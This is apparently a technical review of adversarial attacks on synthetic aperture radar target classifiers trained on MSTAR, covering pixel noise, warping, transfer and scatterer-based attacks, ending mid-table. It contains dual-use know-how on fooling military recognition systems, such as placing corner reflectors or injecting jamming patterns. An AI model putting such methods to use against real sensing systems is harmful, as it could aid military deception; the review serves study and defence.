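# Adversarial Attacks on Radar Image Classifiers and Uncertainty-Aware Defences

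## Radar images, target classifiers and adversarial examples

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes received along a flight path into a detailed image of the ground. It sends out its own microwaves, so it works at night and through cloud and smoke. Aircraft and satellites both carry it. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a paper on simulated attacks against radar classifiers, reports that one company, ICEYE, had a fleet of 48 satellites in June 2025.

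Automatic target recognition (ATR) software identifies objects in sensor images. Over the past decade, ATR for SAR has moved from hand-built statistical methods to neural networks, which score much higher on the standard tests. But, as with networks that classify photographs, an attacker who can compute the right small change to an image can make them misclassify it. How serious this weakness is depends on how radar images are formed and on what the networks have learned from the few images available to researchers.

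### From echoes to an image

The radar points sideways from the aircraft, sends out a pulse and times the echo. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, c, so an echo with delay τ comes from a distance r = cτ/2. This distance gives the first axis of the image, range. Doerry and Dickey, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, describe range as the line-of-sight distance from the radar to the target.

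The second axis, azimuth, runs along the flight path and is harder to resolve. A radar beam spreads with distance, so an antenna that could separate two objects a foot apart from many kilometres away would be far too large to fly. SAR instead uses a small antenna that transmits from many points along the path. The receiver records the strength of each echo and its phase, which is the returning wave's position in its cycle. The phase changes with distance as 4πr/λ, where r is the distance and λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a 1.5 cm change in distance shifts the phase by a full cycle. As the aircraft passes, its distance to any fixed point on the ground shrinks and then grows, so every point produces its own sequence of phases. A computer corrects for one point's sequence and adds up the echoes. Echoes from that point reinforce one another, while those from elsewhere mostly cancel.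 Sandia National Laboratories describes the energy as "mathematically focused".

Lemeire and colleagues describe the usual processing chain in more detail. Each pulse is a chirp, a wave whose frequency sweeps steadily. The receiver removes the carrier wave and samples the remaining signal into a matrix, with time within a pulse along one axis and successive pulses along the other. The range-Doppler algorithm turns this matrix into a grid of complex numbers, and the magnitude of each number gives the brightness of a pixel. Every step before taking the magnitude is linear, so to a good approximation, adding an object to the scene adds that object's complex image to the existing one.

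Radar images are dominated by scatterers, which are points or small structures that send a strong echo back to the radar. Corners are the best scatterers. NASA's *An Introduction to Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) and Its Applications* (2024) explains that a double bounce, off one surface and then another, tends to focus energy back toward the sensor, while vegetation scatters it in many directions. The Alaska Satellite Facility notes that buildings, bridges and other human-made objects act as corner reflectors and appear as bright spots. Smooth surfaces that deflect the pulse away appear black, however large they are.

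Engineers often write a vehicle's radar echo as a sum over its scatterers, E = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes the attributed scattering centre model, in which each term has an amplitude, a position, a length, and parameters for how the echo varies with frequency and viewing angle. The length is zero for a localised scatterer, such as a trihedral (three plates meeting at right angles), and positive for an extended one, such as a long edge or a dihedral (two plates).

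The vehicle blocks the radar beam, which leaves a dark patch behind it in the image. This radar shadow carries some information about the vehicle's outline, and it grows longer as the radar looks from a lower angle. Tall objects cause a further distortion called layover. Their tops are closer to the radar than their bases, so echoes from the tops overlap other signals in the image.

The ground around the vehicle looks grainy because of speckle. Each resolution cell, the smallest patch the radar can separate, contains many blades of grass and lumps of soil, whose echoes reinforce one another in some cells and cancel in others. *Deep Learning Methods For Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Despeckling* (2020) gives the standard model as y = xn, where y is the observed value, x the underlying reflectivity and n a random factor. Speckle multiplies the signal, unlike the additive noise of a camera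 sensor. It is strongest in relative terms where no single reflector dominates, so farmland has a salt-and-pepper look in a SAR image, while direct reflections from buildings are intense and nearly free of grain.

A vehicle's radar image changes with the viewpoint. Only the part of the vehicle that faces the radar returns a strong echo, so turning the vehicle switches some scatterers off and others on, and moves the shadow. People used to photographs find such images hard to read, and NASA warns that their interpretation "is not straightforward", partly because of the side-looking geometry. Users who have many images and little time depend on software. Lemeire and colleagues conclude from this that the victim probably relies on an algorithm that the attacker can exploit, and that the attacker has less need to keep the change invisible. For example, an extra bright dot on a radar image of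 a tank may not arouse suspicion, whereas an odd patch on a photograph of the tank would.

### MSTAR and the networks that score 99%

Most of the experiments use MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public set of SAR images that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and Air Force Research Laboratory developed in the 1990s. Its ten vehicle types are the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2 armoured vehicles, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. An X-band radar (wavelength about 3 cm) with a resolution of one foot (0.3 m) imaged each vehicle from all sides at intervals of about one degree. Researchers usually use images of 128 by 128 pixels, with the vehicle near the centre, and many crop them to the central 88 by 88.

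Under the standard protocol, a network trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17° (the beam's angle below the horizontal) and is tested on images taken at 15°. With one vehicle of each type, there are 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images. Including the other BMP-2s and T-72s in the set raises the totals to 3,671 and 3,203.

These are small numbers for a neural network. The usual choice is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image in successive layers and ends with one score for each vehicle type. *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images* describes A-ConvNets, the design that later attack papers use most. Ordinary convolutional networks overfitted MSTAR badly, memorising the training images, so A-ConvNets reduces the number of adjustable parameters by leaving out the fully connected layers usually placed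 at the end. It reached an average accuracy of 99% on the ten types.

Scores of 97 to 99% have since become common, but not every network reaches them. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained eight networks and obtained scores between 92.8% and 98.2%, with 95.7% for A-ConvNet. Their largest network scored only 55% until they started its training from weights learned on ordinary photographs, which raised its score to 98%.

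### What the score leaves out

A network can classify most MSTAR images correctly even when the vehicle is removed. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every training and test image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With the surroundings blanked out instead, it scored 98.5%.

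The likely reason is that all the images of a given class show the same physical scene from different angles, as Lemeire and colleagues point out. Each vehicle type therefore has its own patch of grass, which appears in both the training and test sets. Li and colleagues found that the ratio of vehicle brightness to background brightness also differs between classes, in nearly the same pattern in both sets, so a network can use it to help identify the class. When they evened out that ratio by rescaling the background at random, the networks relied on the ground less, but the larger ones still used its texture. Details of the original data collection might show whether this explanation is right, but they are not public.

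Li and colleagues also measured how much each network depends on the ground when given the whole image. They divided each image into target, shadow and clutter (the surrounding ground) and computed Shapley values, a game-theory measure of each region's contribution. Each value is the average rise in the correct class's score when that region is added to various combinations of the others. The clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50% across the eight networks. In A-ConvNet it was 36%, compared with 45% for the target. Cropping images to 88 by 88 pixels reduces this dependence but does not remove it, because some ground remains.

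Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled *ATRNet-STAR*, a newer collection of images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes, because over half of the studies in the field still relied on MSTAR, where scores were already close to the maximum. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes from this set and tested it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell from 96.8% on held-out images of the training scenes to 22.8% on the new scenes. Blanking out the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the changed ground had been misleading the network.

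Viewing angle matters about as much. With the amount of training data held fixed, Shaya's networks averaged 57% accuracy when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Both experiments use ATRNet-STAR, which has four times as many classes as MSTAR, so their results don't measure the field accuracy of an MSTAR classifier. But they show that a 99% score under the MSTAR protocol, with a 2° gap between training and test angles and the same grass in both sets, doesn't establish how a classifier performs in harder conditions.

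The same reservation applies to attacks. An attack that changes the pixels beside a vehicle may succeed on an MSTAR network because that network has learned to recognise a patch of grass. A network trained on many scenes may lack that weakness but have others.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let f(x) be the name that a classifier gives to an image x, and let y be the true label. Suppose that the classifier starts out right, so that f(x) = y. An adversarial example is an altered image x + d for which

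f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here d is the change to the input, ‖d‖ is its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. Size can mean the largest change to any single pixel, the length of d as a vector, or the number of pixels changed, and a budget in one measure does not convert directly into another. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong name, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong name. The attacker usually searches for the d within the budget that most increases the classifier's loss, the quantity that training reduces. Gradient attacks search by calculating how the loss changes with each pixel.

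That calculation distinguishes an attack from random noise. In a simplified classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the 7,744 pixels in an 88 by 88 image, with weights of equal size but mixed sign. If every pixel moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the score grows with the square root of the number of pixels. If an attacker instead matches the direction of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight, all the effects add up, and the change in the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels. For this image, the attack changes the score 88 times as much as typical random noise, although each pixel still moves by only ε. Real networks are not weighted sums, so the factor will differ, but their response to small changes is close enough to linear for the argument to apply.

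SAR researchers have long tested classifiers against random noise. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list a common test that adds Gaussian noise until it has ten times the signal's power. Passing this test doesn't show that a classifier can resist adversarial noise, which is computed to cause errors and can change the predicted class even when it is far weaker.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the classifier, including its weights, while a black-box attack does not. In one common black-box method, the attacker builds a substitute network, computes adversarial examples on it, and hopes they transfer, meaning that they fool a classifier other than the one they were computed on. Transfer is fairly easy when both networks are trained on the same MSTAR images. Lemeire and colleagues note that an attacker's data may differ from the victim's,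 and that this can weaken transfer.

Attacks also differ in where the change happens. A digital attack edits the stored image, so the attacker needs access to the computer system between the radar and the classifier. An attack on the scene requires access only to the ground: the attacker places corner reflectors on or near the vehicle, and the radar records the change. Scene attacks are more worrying, but the evidence for them is thinner. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has yet demonstrated one on a real radar, and every published test runs in simulation. Some edits fall between the two types because they imitate radar physics but give no way to carry them out. One example is a bright dot inside a radar shadow, where no beam reaches the ground to produce an echo. Keeping ε small does not solve this problem, because a faint pattern spread over every pixel can be just as impossible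 to build.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, or fooling rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. Counting only correctly classified images excludes the classifier's ordinary mistakes. If a classifier is right on 98% of clean images and an attack has a success rate of 60%, the classifier still labels about 39% of all images correctly under attack. The rate means little unless the reader also knows the attack's budget and whether the attack was white-box.

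### Two ways to be "less fooled"

A defence can help in two ways. It can keep the classifier naming the object correctly despite the change, which lowers the attack success rate. Or it can make the classifier report high uncertainty when it gives the wrong name, so that a human analyst gets a warning even though the attack still counts as successful under the usual metric. The second kind of defence needs a numerical measure of uncertainty and a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. A Bayesian neural network offers one such measure, because its weights are probability distributions and repeated runs on one image can give different results.

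Attack success rate and the number of undetected errors can rank classifiers differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose two classifiers both identify the same 100 images correctly before an attack. Under attack, classifier A gets 30 wrong and never raises an alarm, while classifier B gets 70 wrong but raises an alarm on 60 of those. A is much better by attack success rate, at 30% against 70%, but B has only 10 undetected errors to A's 30. Which one a user should prefer depends on whether an analyst is free to look at the flagged images and on how often B also flags clean ones. A system that flagged every image would catch every attack but be useless. Even a correct alarm leaves the vehicle unidentified, which may be all the attacker wanted.

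Ordinary classifiers are poorly suited to giving such warnings because they spread a total probability of one over the known vehicle types, with no option for "none of these" or "unclear". Shaya observed the effect without an attacker, in networks that had training images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and none of the other ten at that angle. At a gap of 45°, the networks labelled 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the 30. Such errors are a problem for anyone who has to act on the labels, because they come without a warning. Shaya calls them confident identifications, which goes somewhat beyond the results, since these count the labels but do not report their probabilities.

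Shaya proposes a simple alarm for this case. It compares the known viewing angle with the angles on file for each candidate vehicle and sends the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This doesn't require a better network, but it would not catch an adversarial example, because an attacker can alter an image taken from a familiar angle. Detecting the attack would then have to rely on the image itself.

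## Noise and warping applied to the pixels of a radar image

The simplest attacks on a radar classifier change the finished image. These methods come from research on photographs, and radar papers still compare new attacks with them.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

L is the classifier's loss on the image x, given its true label. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate, brightening the pixel by ε if the sign is positive and darkening it by ε if the sign is negative, so almost every pixel changes by the maximum allowed.

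The linear classifier described earlier, with its 7,744 pixels, gives an idea of the damage. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, that the weighted sum is the correct vehicle type's lead over its nearest rival, and that the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.05. A change of 0.01 in one pixel then shifts the lead by only about 0.0005, but FGSM makes all the shifts add up:

7,744 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 3.9

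When a classifier chooses between two types, a lead of 3.9 corresponds to a probability of 98%. The attack cuts the lead to zero and the probability to 50%, while changing each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range.

FGSM assumes that the gradient at the original image still holds at the end of the step. In a real network it doesn't quite, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues described in 2017, therefore takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

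xₜ₊₁ = Clip_ε(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Clip_ε keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. On the linear classifier, PGD produces the same image as FGSM because the signs of the gradient never change. On a network, PGD can adjust its direction as the gradient changes, and with enough steps it usually does more damage than FGSM for the same ε. A common variant, MI-FGSM, adds momentum by combining each new gradient with a decaying sum of the earlier ones, which keeps the search from zigzagging. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that causes an error, rather than working within a fixed limit on the size of the change.

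### Moving the image instead of adding to it

All these methods add noise to the image. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warps the image instead, as if it were printed on a flexible sheet. Its method, Space-Reweighted Adversarial Warping (SRAW), searches for the slight distortion that most disrupts the classifier's prediction.

The distortion depends on nine control points, each at the centre of a cell in a grid laid over the image. When the attack shifts these points, a thin-plate spline works out where everything else should go. The name comes from the way a thin metal plate bends when someone pins it at a few places: it passes through the pins and curves as little as possible in between. A location (u, v) moves to a new horizontal position

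u′ = a₁ + a₂u + a₃v + Σ wᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² ln r,

where rᵢ is the distance from (u, v) to control point i. The first three terms shift, stretch or shear the image as a whole, and the sum adds the local bends. A second formula of the same form gives the vertical position. Solving a set of linear equations yields the coefficients, and interpolation between neighbouring pixels then fills in the brightness values of the warped image.

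The attacker chooses only 18 numbers, two coordinates for each of nine control points, whereas FGSM chooses thousands. The search still uses gradients, and the chain rule converts each pixel's effect on the loss into the effect of each control point. Zhang and colleagues found that a single gradient can be noisy, so they average gradients over several warped copies of the image and add momentum before taking a step. After each step, they pull back any point that has moved too far.

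How far a point may move depends on where it lies. Points on the vehicle have a tight limit, r_fg, and points on the surrounding ground have a looser one, r_bg, so the vehicle keeps its shape while the ground around it shifts. This choice assumes that classifiers depend heavily on the ground and that people are less likely to notice changes there.

### Success rates and the missing budgets

The current version of the letter reports white-box attacks on eight classifiers trained on MSTAR. On average, FGSM fooled them on 69.75% of the images they had classified correctly, PGD on 72.95% and SRAW on 78.62%. An earlier version covers five classifiers, with similar averages of 69.36% for FGSM, 74.26% for PGD and 78.35% for SRAW. These networks had no defence, but Zhang and colleagues attacked defended ones separately.

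The averages combine quite different results for individual networks. In the five-network version, FGSM fooled PyramidNet on 59% of images and ResNext on 83%. SRAW had the highest fooling rate on every network, but its lead over PGD was only 2.6 to 5.8 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues define a budget ε for the noise attacks and limits r_fg and r_bg for the warp, but they don't state the values used for their main results. Their image-quality measurements on VGG, one of the five networks, allow a partial estimate of how large the changes were. One of these measurements is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the mean squared change per pixel. If the peak is the full brightness range, as is usual, FGSM's PSNR of 31.24 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.7% of that range, or about 7 grey levels out of 255. No pixel can change by more than ε,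 so ε was at least that large. On the linear classifier above, a step of this size would shift the lead by more than 10.

This also helps show whether the comparison between the attacks is fair. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *TAN*, ran MI-FGSM against six MSTAR networks with changes of about 2.8% of the brightness range. DenseNet121 then classified no images correctly, and ResNet50 just under 1%. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the same attack at about the same size fooled their DenseNet on only 64% of images and their ResNet on 75%. Some difference is natural because the two teams trained their networks separately, but this one is large. Oddly, FGSM also slightly outdid PGD on VGG and ResNext, which shouldn't happen often if PGD has the same limit on pixel changes and enough steps.

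The noise attacks in this comparison probably weren't running at full strength. If so, undefended MSTAR networks are even easier to fool than a rate of 70 to 80% suggests, and SRAW's lead of a few points is weak evidence that warping beats noise. The experiment does show that moving nine points a short way is enough to make accurate classifiers fail on most images.

### Whether anyone would see the change

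Papers on adversarial examples often describe the changes as too small to see. Wan, Liu and colleagues, in *Fast sparse adversarial attack for synthetic aperture radar target recognition*, write of perturbations "not easily detected by the human eye". Zhang and colleagues, however, argue that an effective attack on a SAR image often needs a visible change, because the image contains little information, mostly a cluster of bright points on dull ground. They present SRAW as a way to resolve this conflict between effectiveness and invisibility.

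Their measurements on VGG allow a check because they also give the success rate on the same network. The fourth column of the table below is calculated from the PSNR as before. SSIM compares the local pattern of brightness and contrast in two images, and LPIPS compares the responses the images produce in a neural network. For identical images, SSIM equals 1 and LPIPS equals 0.

| Attack | Success on VGG | PSNR (dB) | Typical change (grey levels of 255) | SSIM | LPIPS |
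|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.1% | 31.24 | 7.0 | 0.457 | 0.380 |
| MI-FGSM | 73.4% | 30.85 | 7.3 | 0.437 | 0.405 |
| PGD | 78.1% | 31.48 | 6.8 | 0.511 | 0.344 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 75.5% | 29.01 | 9.0 | 0.563 | 0.352 |
| LoRa-PGD | 80.1% | 28.91 | 9.1 | 0.525 | 0.472 |
| DeCoWa | 76.5% | 26.86 | 11.6 | 0.472 | 0.383 |
| SRAW | 81.2% | 30.09 | 8.0 | 0.572 | 0.293 |

LoRa-PGD restricts PGD to simple, low-rank patterns, and DeCoWa is an earlier attack that also uses warping. SRAW has the best SSIM and LPIPS scores, even though it changes the pixel values by more than FGSM or PGD. This is possible because a warp can slide a patch of grainy ground sideways by a pixel, which changes nearly every value in the patch but still leaves it looking like grainy ground. FGSM instead adds a new grain pattern on top of the existing one.

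All seven attacks change the image substantially by these measures. An SSIM of 0.57 is better than 0.46, but it is weak support for calling a change "imperceptible". But any rearrangement of the grain lowers SSIM, even one that a person would never notice, so a low value doesn't prove that the change is visible. Zhang and colleagues rely on example images and these metrics, which come from research on ordinary photographs. Asking radar analysts to pick out the altered images would be a much better test.

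Speckle multiplies the radar signal, so natural grain is strong on bright surfaces and faint on dark ones, whereas FGSM shifts dark and bright pixels by the same amount. When Li and colleagues rescaled the ground in MSTAR images, they aimed for a vehicle whose average brightness was about 3.5 to 5 times that of its surroundings. At these ratios, a uniform shift is several times larger relative to the ground's brightness than to the vehicle's, though the speckle of the grass may hide it. A radar shadow is nearly black and has little grain, so seven grey levels of added noise should show up most clearly there, where analysts might notice it and software could look for it.

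### How much the classifiers depend on the ground

SRAW's loose limit on the background makes sense only if the background influences the classifier's output. The blanking experiments by Shaya and the Shapley values from Li and colleagues both indicate that it does. An older experiment tested this more directly by hiding parts of the test images given to an already trained network.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues used a network based on AlexNet, an early network designed for photographs. It scored 98% on the ten MSTAR vehicle types. They divided each test image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and painted one or two of these black. With only the clutter visible, the network still identified 23% of the vehicles, compared with 10% for guessing. With the clutter hidden and the vehicle visible, its accuracy fell to about a third. With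 both visible, it was 65%.

The network used the background to recognise some vehicle types but not others. It recognised the BTR-70 in 70% of the images that showed only the background, and in about 5% of those that showed only the vehicle. It recognised the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun in 4% of the background-only images and 99% of the vehicle-only images.

Belloni and colleagues are cautious about the causes of these results. Radar waves can bounce between a vehicle and the ground and return late, so pixels outside the vehicle's outline may hold information about it. Black patches also look like radar shadow, and they produce images unlike anything in the training set. The network scored 97% on the ZIL-131 truck from clutter alone, but this may be because it defaults to "ZIL-131" when no class clearly fits. A network that gave every image that label would score 100% on the truck and 0% on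 everything else. The BTR-70 is better evidence that the network relies on the background, since a network can have only one default answer.

The same caution applies to the low score for vehicles without clutter. Shaya's blanking experiment showed that the vehicle alone carries enough information to classify it. The network of Belloni and colleagues was never trained on images with black backgrounds, which probably explains part of its fall to a third.

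Training also seems to affect how much a network relies on the background. The 98% network was trained on images shifted at random, so that vehicles appeared in different places. A second network trained without these shifts scored 95.5% and, for several vehicle types, seemed to depend more on the background than on the vehicle. Li and colleagues found a related pattern in A-ConvNet, where the clutter's share of the decision rose early in training. They also found that the finished network recognised the four vehicle types with the lowest contrast against the ground even though the vehicle region lowered its score for the correct answer.

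By contrast, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reports that a network trained on MSTAR uses only the target, not the clutter. Its main evidence is a set of heat maps made with Grad-CAM, a technique that uses gradients to highlight the regions behind a decision. But Grad-CAM maps made by Zhang and colleagues show more attention on the background than on the vehicle. Both results can be right, because the networks differ. Still, a heat map is a weaker test than removing a region and counting the errors, and the removal experiments suggest that the background does matter. The 2022 study gives good reason to doubt that every MSTAR classifier relies on the background, but not to doubt that many do.

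When a classifier gives weight to the ground, an attacker has more pixels to work with. In the linear example, the total shift is the sum of the contributions from all pixels, and ground fills most of an MSTAR image. Suppose the vehicle covers a tenth of the 7,744 pixels. If the classifier gave the ground no weight and the vehicle's weights stayed the same, the attack would shift the lead by 0.39 instead of 3.9. SRAW exploits the ground pixels through its looser limit on the background.

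Reliance on the background can't be the whole explanation. Networks for photographs are just as vulnerable to FGSM, although their images lack MSTAR's distinctive patches of grass. Du and colleagues also describe earlier work that achieved high success rates with perturbations confined to the target region. And since SRAW moves both the vehicle and the ground, its overall success rate doesn't show which movement caused the misclassifications. A direct test would compare networks that rely on the background to different degrees, such as the eight that Li and colleagues measured, to see whether the most reliant ones are also the easiest to fool.

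Researchers are still trying to reduce this reliance. *Feature Disentanglement Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025) separates target features from background features inside the network and reports a 2% gain in accuracy over other advanced methods on MSTAR and a set of ship images. The gain was measured on unaltered images, so it does not show whether such a network also withstands attacks.

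### Attacking a network without seeing it

White-box attacks require the classifier's weights, which a military user is unlikely to publish. Attackers without the weights design the attack on a substitute network, usually called the surrogate, and rely on it transferring to the target. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks in computer vision, distinguishes transfer between network designs, between tasks and between datasets. Experiments on MSTAR mostly test transfer between designs, the easiest of the three, with every network trained on the same images.

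Du and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of this kind for SAR, by their own account. Their Transferable Adversarial Network (TAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator takes a clean image x and produces an altered image x̃ in one pass. The attenuator takes x̃ and tries to undo the attack with slight changes of its own, while keeping clean images recognisable. The generator learns by minimising

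¼ · L₁ + ¼ · L₂ + ½ · ‖x̃ − x‖,

where L₁ is small when x̃ fools the surrogate, L₂ is small when x̃ still fools it after the attenuator has done its work, and the last term keeps the change small. The idea is that an attack which survives an opponent's repairs will also survive the differences between one network and another. The generator gets three rounds of training for each round of the attenuator, since an attenuator that learned too fast would leave the generator with nothing to build on.

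The experiment used six network designs, with each serving in turn as the surrogate and the other five as victims. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The victims' figures are averages calculated for this report from the published results.

| Surrogate | Surrogate itself, under MI-FGSM | Victims, under MI-FGSM | Victims, under TAN |
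|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.0% | 19% | 9% |
| ResNet50 | 1.0% | 20% | 10% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.0% | 26% | 15% |
| InceptionV3 | 0.0% | 34% | 15% |
| Mobilenet | 8.3% | 59% | 15% |
| Shufflenet | 0.0% | 65% | 20% |

Across all thirty pairs, TAN reduced the victim classifiers' accuracy to 14%, compared with 37% for MI-FGSM and 31% for the best of the six rival methods. The changes were typically 2.6% of the brightness range, about as large as those of Zhang and colleagues.

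In the middle columns, MI-FGSM fools Shufflenet every time, but the same images fool the other networks only about a third of the time. White-box success is therefore a poor predictor of transfer. The choice of surrogate also matters a great deal. MI-FGSM examples computed on DenseNet121 work about as well as those from a TAN trained on Shufflenet.

Targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones. TAN made the victim classifiers output the chosen class for 48 to 81% of images, depending on the pair. MI-FGSM examples computed on ShuffleNet did so for only 16 to 19%, not far above the 10% expected by chance. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a method for transferring targeted attacks in *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition*.

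Other researchers have tried to improve transfer by using speckle, the grain characteristic of radar images. The gradient for a single image depends partly on that image's accidental speckle pattern, and two networks are unlikely to have learned the same response to it. Several attacks therefore suppress or vary the speckle while computing the change, including the speckle-variant attack that Peng and colleagues published in 2022. Lemeire and colleagues describe a related family of methods that disturb the surrogate's middle layers instead of its final answer. The attacker pushes the altered image's features as far as possible from those of the original, which tends to help because networks have more in common in their middle layers than in their last steps.

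More recent work either attacks new kinds of model or questions the assumptions of earlier tests. *MAS-PD* attacks vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and weigh them against one another, because most earlier work had dealt with convolutional networks. Kim, Han and colleagues warn in *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification* that an attack confined to the target area may fit the surrogate too closely and so fail on the victim.

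The results for SRAW seem consistent with that warning, since it disturbs the ground freely and transfers well. In the five-network version, examples computed on one network lowered the accuracy of the others by 73% on average, not far below the white-box success rate. TAN's average drop was larger, about 83 percentage points, but it was tested on a different set of networks, and Zhang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

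These numbers may also arise because networks trained on the same MSTAR images all learned the same accidental clues, such as the patches of grass. An attack that spoils those clues for one network would then spoil them for the rest. MSTAR experiments can't show whether a victim network trained on other images would share the weakness.

*Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) addresses this gap by studying an attacker who has only computer-simulated radar images and must fool a network trained on measured ones. It uses a public dataset that pairs the two kinds. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* defines the scenario as one in which the attacker doesn't know the victim network's design, weights, training data or outputs. This is much closer to the position of a real adversary, who can build a computer model of a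 vehicle but has no access to the other side's image archive.

### Access to the stored image

Even a perfect transfer attack faces the main objection, which is that someone still has to change the pixels. The image travels from the radar to a processor and on to the classifier, and an attacker who can write to it along the way has already broken into the system. Such an attacker has little reason to use gradients, because they could delete the file, paste in a picture of an empty field or alter the classifier's output.

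One reason to add noise to an image rather than delete or replace it is that noise may be harder to notice. A missing file or an image of the wrong field may conflict with other records of the same place, while an image with a little noise still shows the right scene with a vehicle in the right position. An analyst who opened it would see nothing wrong except a strange label. This is a fair point, but it depends on the noise being hard to see, and the measurements on VGG give only modest support for that.

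The practical demands on an intruder have also fallen. The published version of *TAN* reports that TAN takes about 2 milliseconds per image once its generator is trained, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM and 60 for the slowest rivals. At that speed, software hidden in the processing chain could alter images as they pass. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* computes a single pattern that fools several networks on a large share of images, without access to the victim's training data. An attacker could prepare this pattern in advance and add it to each image that comes through. Both results make an intrusion more useful, but the attacker still has to get into the processing chain.

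An attacker might instead introduce the pattern through the radar's antenna. Du and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which the attacker transmits a jamming signal that the radar processes together with the real echoes. Since the processing is linear until the last step, a suitable signal would in principle add a chosen pattern to the image. But the attacker would need to know the radar's waveform and timing very precisely. Warping is even further from practice, because the attacker would have to shift the ground echoes by different amounts in different places. Zhang and colleagues leave its physical feasibility to future work.

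The best argument for pixel attacks is that they test the classifier, whether or not anyone could carry them out. If a network fails when every pixel moves by seven grey levels, its 99% score depends on something fragile. But passing the test shows only that the network tolerates small changes spread across the whole image, whereas an object placed on the ground makes a large change in a few pixels. A metal corner reflector, for example, can turn a dark pixel into one of the brightest in the image, a change of far more than seven grey levels. Attacks that add a handful of scatterers to the image make larger changes of this kind, which a person might be able to reproduce with real objects.

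## Attacks restricted to a few added scatterers

An attacker who can't edit the stored image can still put metal objects on or near the vehicle. This gives the attacker far fewer options than editing pixels, because each object adds a bright spot whose shape depends mostly on the radar. Attacks designed for this limit search over descriptions of objects instead of pixel values.

### Why noise gave way to objects

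The change came mainly because attackers have difficulty reaching the stored image. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) starts from this problem.

Pixel noise is also easy to filter out. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022), the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled eight MSTAR networks on 99.8% of images. After the altered images were passed through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, the success rate fell to 1.1%. The rate for PGD fell from 42.4% to 3.1%. The rate for the paper's own method, using a single simulated scatterer, fell only from 53.7% to 40.1%. Filters like this are commonly used to reduce speckle, so an attack that can't survive one may fail before the image reaches the classifier.

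Some pixel attacks change only a few pixels, producing isolated bright pixels with hard edges. These do not resemble a real object, because a radar spreads every echo over several pixels. An attack must model that spreading to imitate a real object.

### From a piece of metal to a bright spot

The attributed scattering centre model provides one. Potter and Moses (1997), in *Attributed scattering centers for SAR ATR*, proposed describing scatterers with a few physically meaningful parameters, as an aid to recognising targets. The attack papers use a seven-parameter version that Gerry, Potter and colleagues published in 1999. It gives the echo of one scatterer as

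E(f, φ) = A · (jf/f₀)^α · exp(−j4πf(x cos φ + y sin φ)/c) · sinc(2πfℓ sin(φ − φ₀)/c) · exp(−2πfγ sin φ)

Here f is the radar frequency, f₀ the centre of the radar's frequency band, φ the viewing angle at one moment of the flight, c the speed of light and j the square root of −1. The other symbols are the seven parameters.

| Parameter | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Amplitude | Sets the strength of the echo |
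| x | Position in range | Moves the spot toward or away from the radar |
| y | Position in azimuth | Moves the spot along the flight direction |
| α | Frequency dependence | Makes the echo grow or shrink with frequency, depending on the object's geometry |
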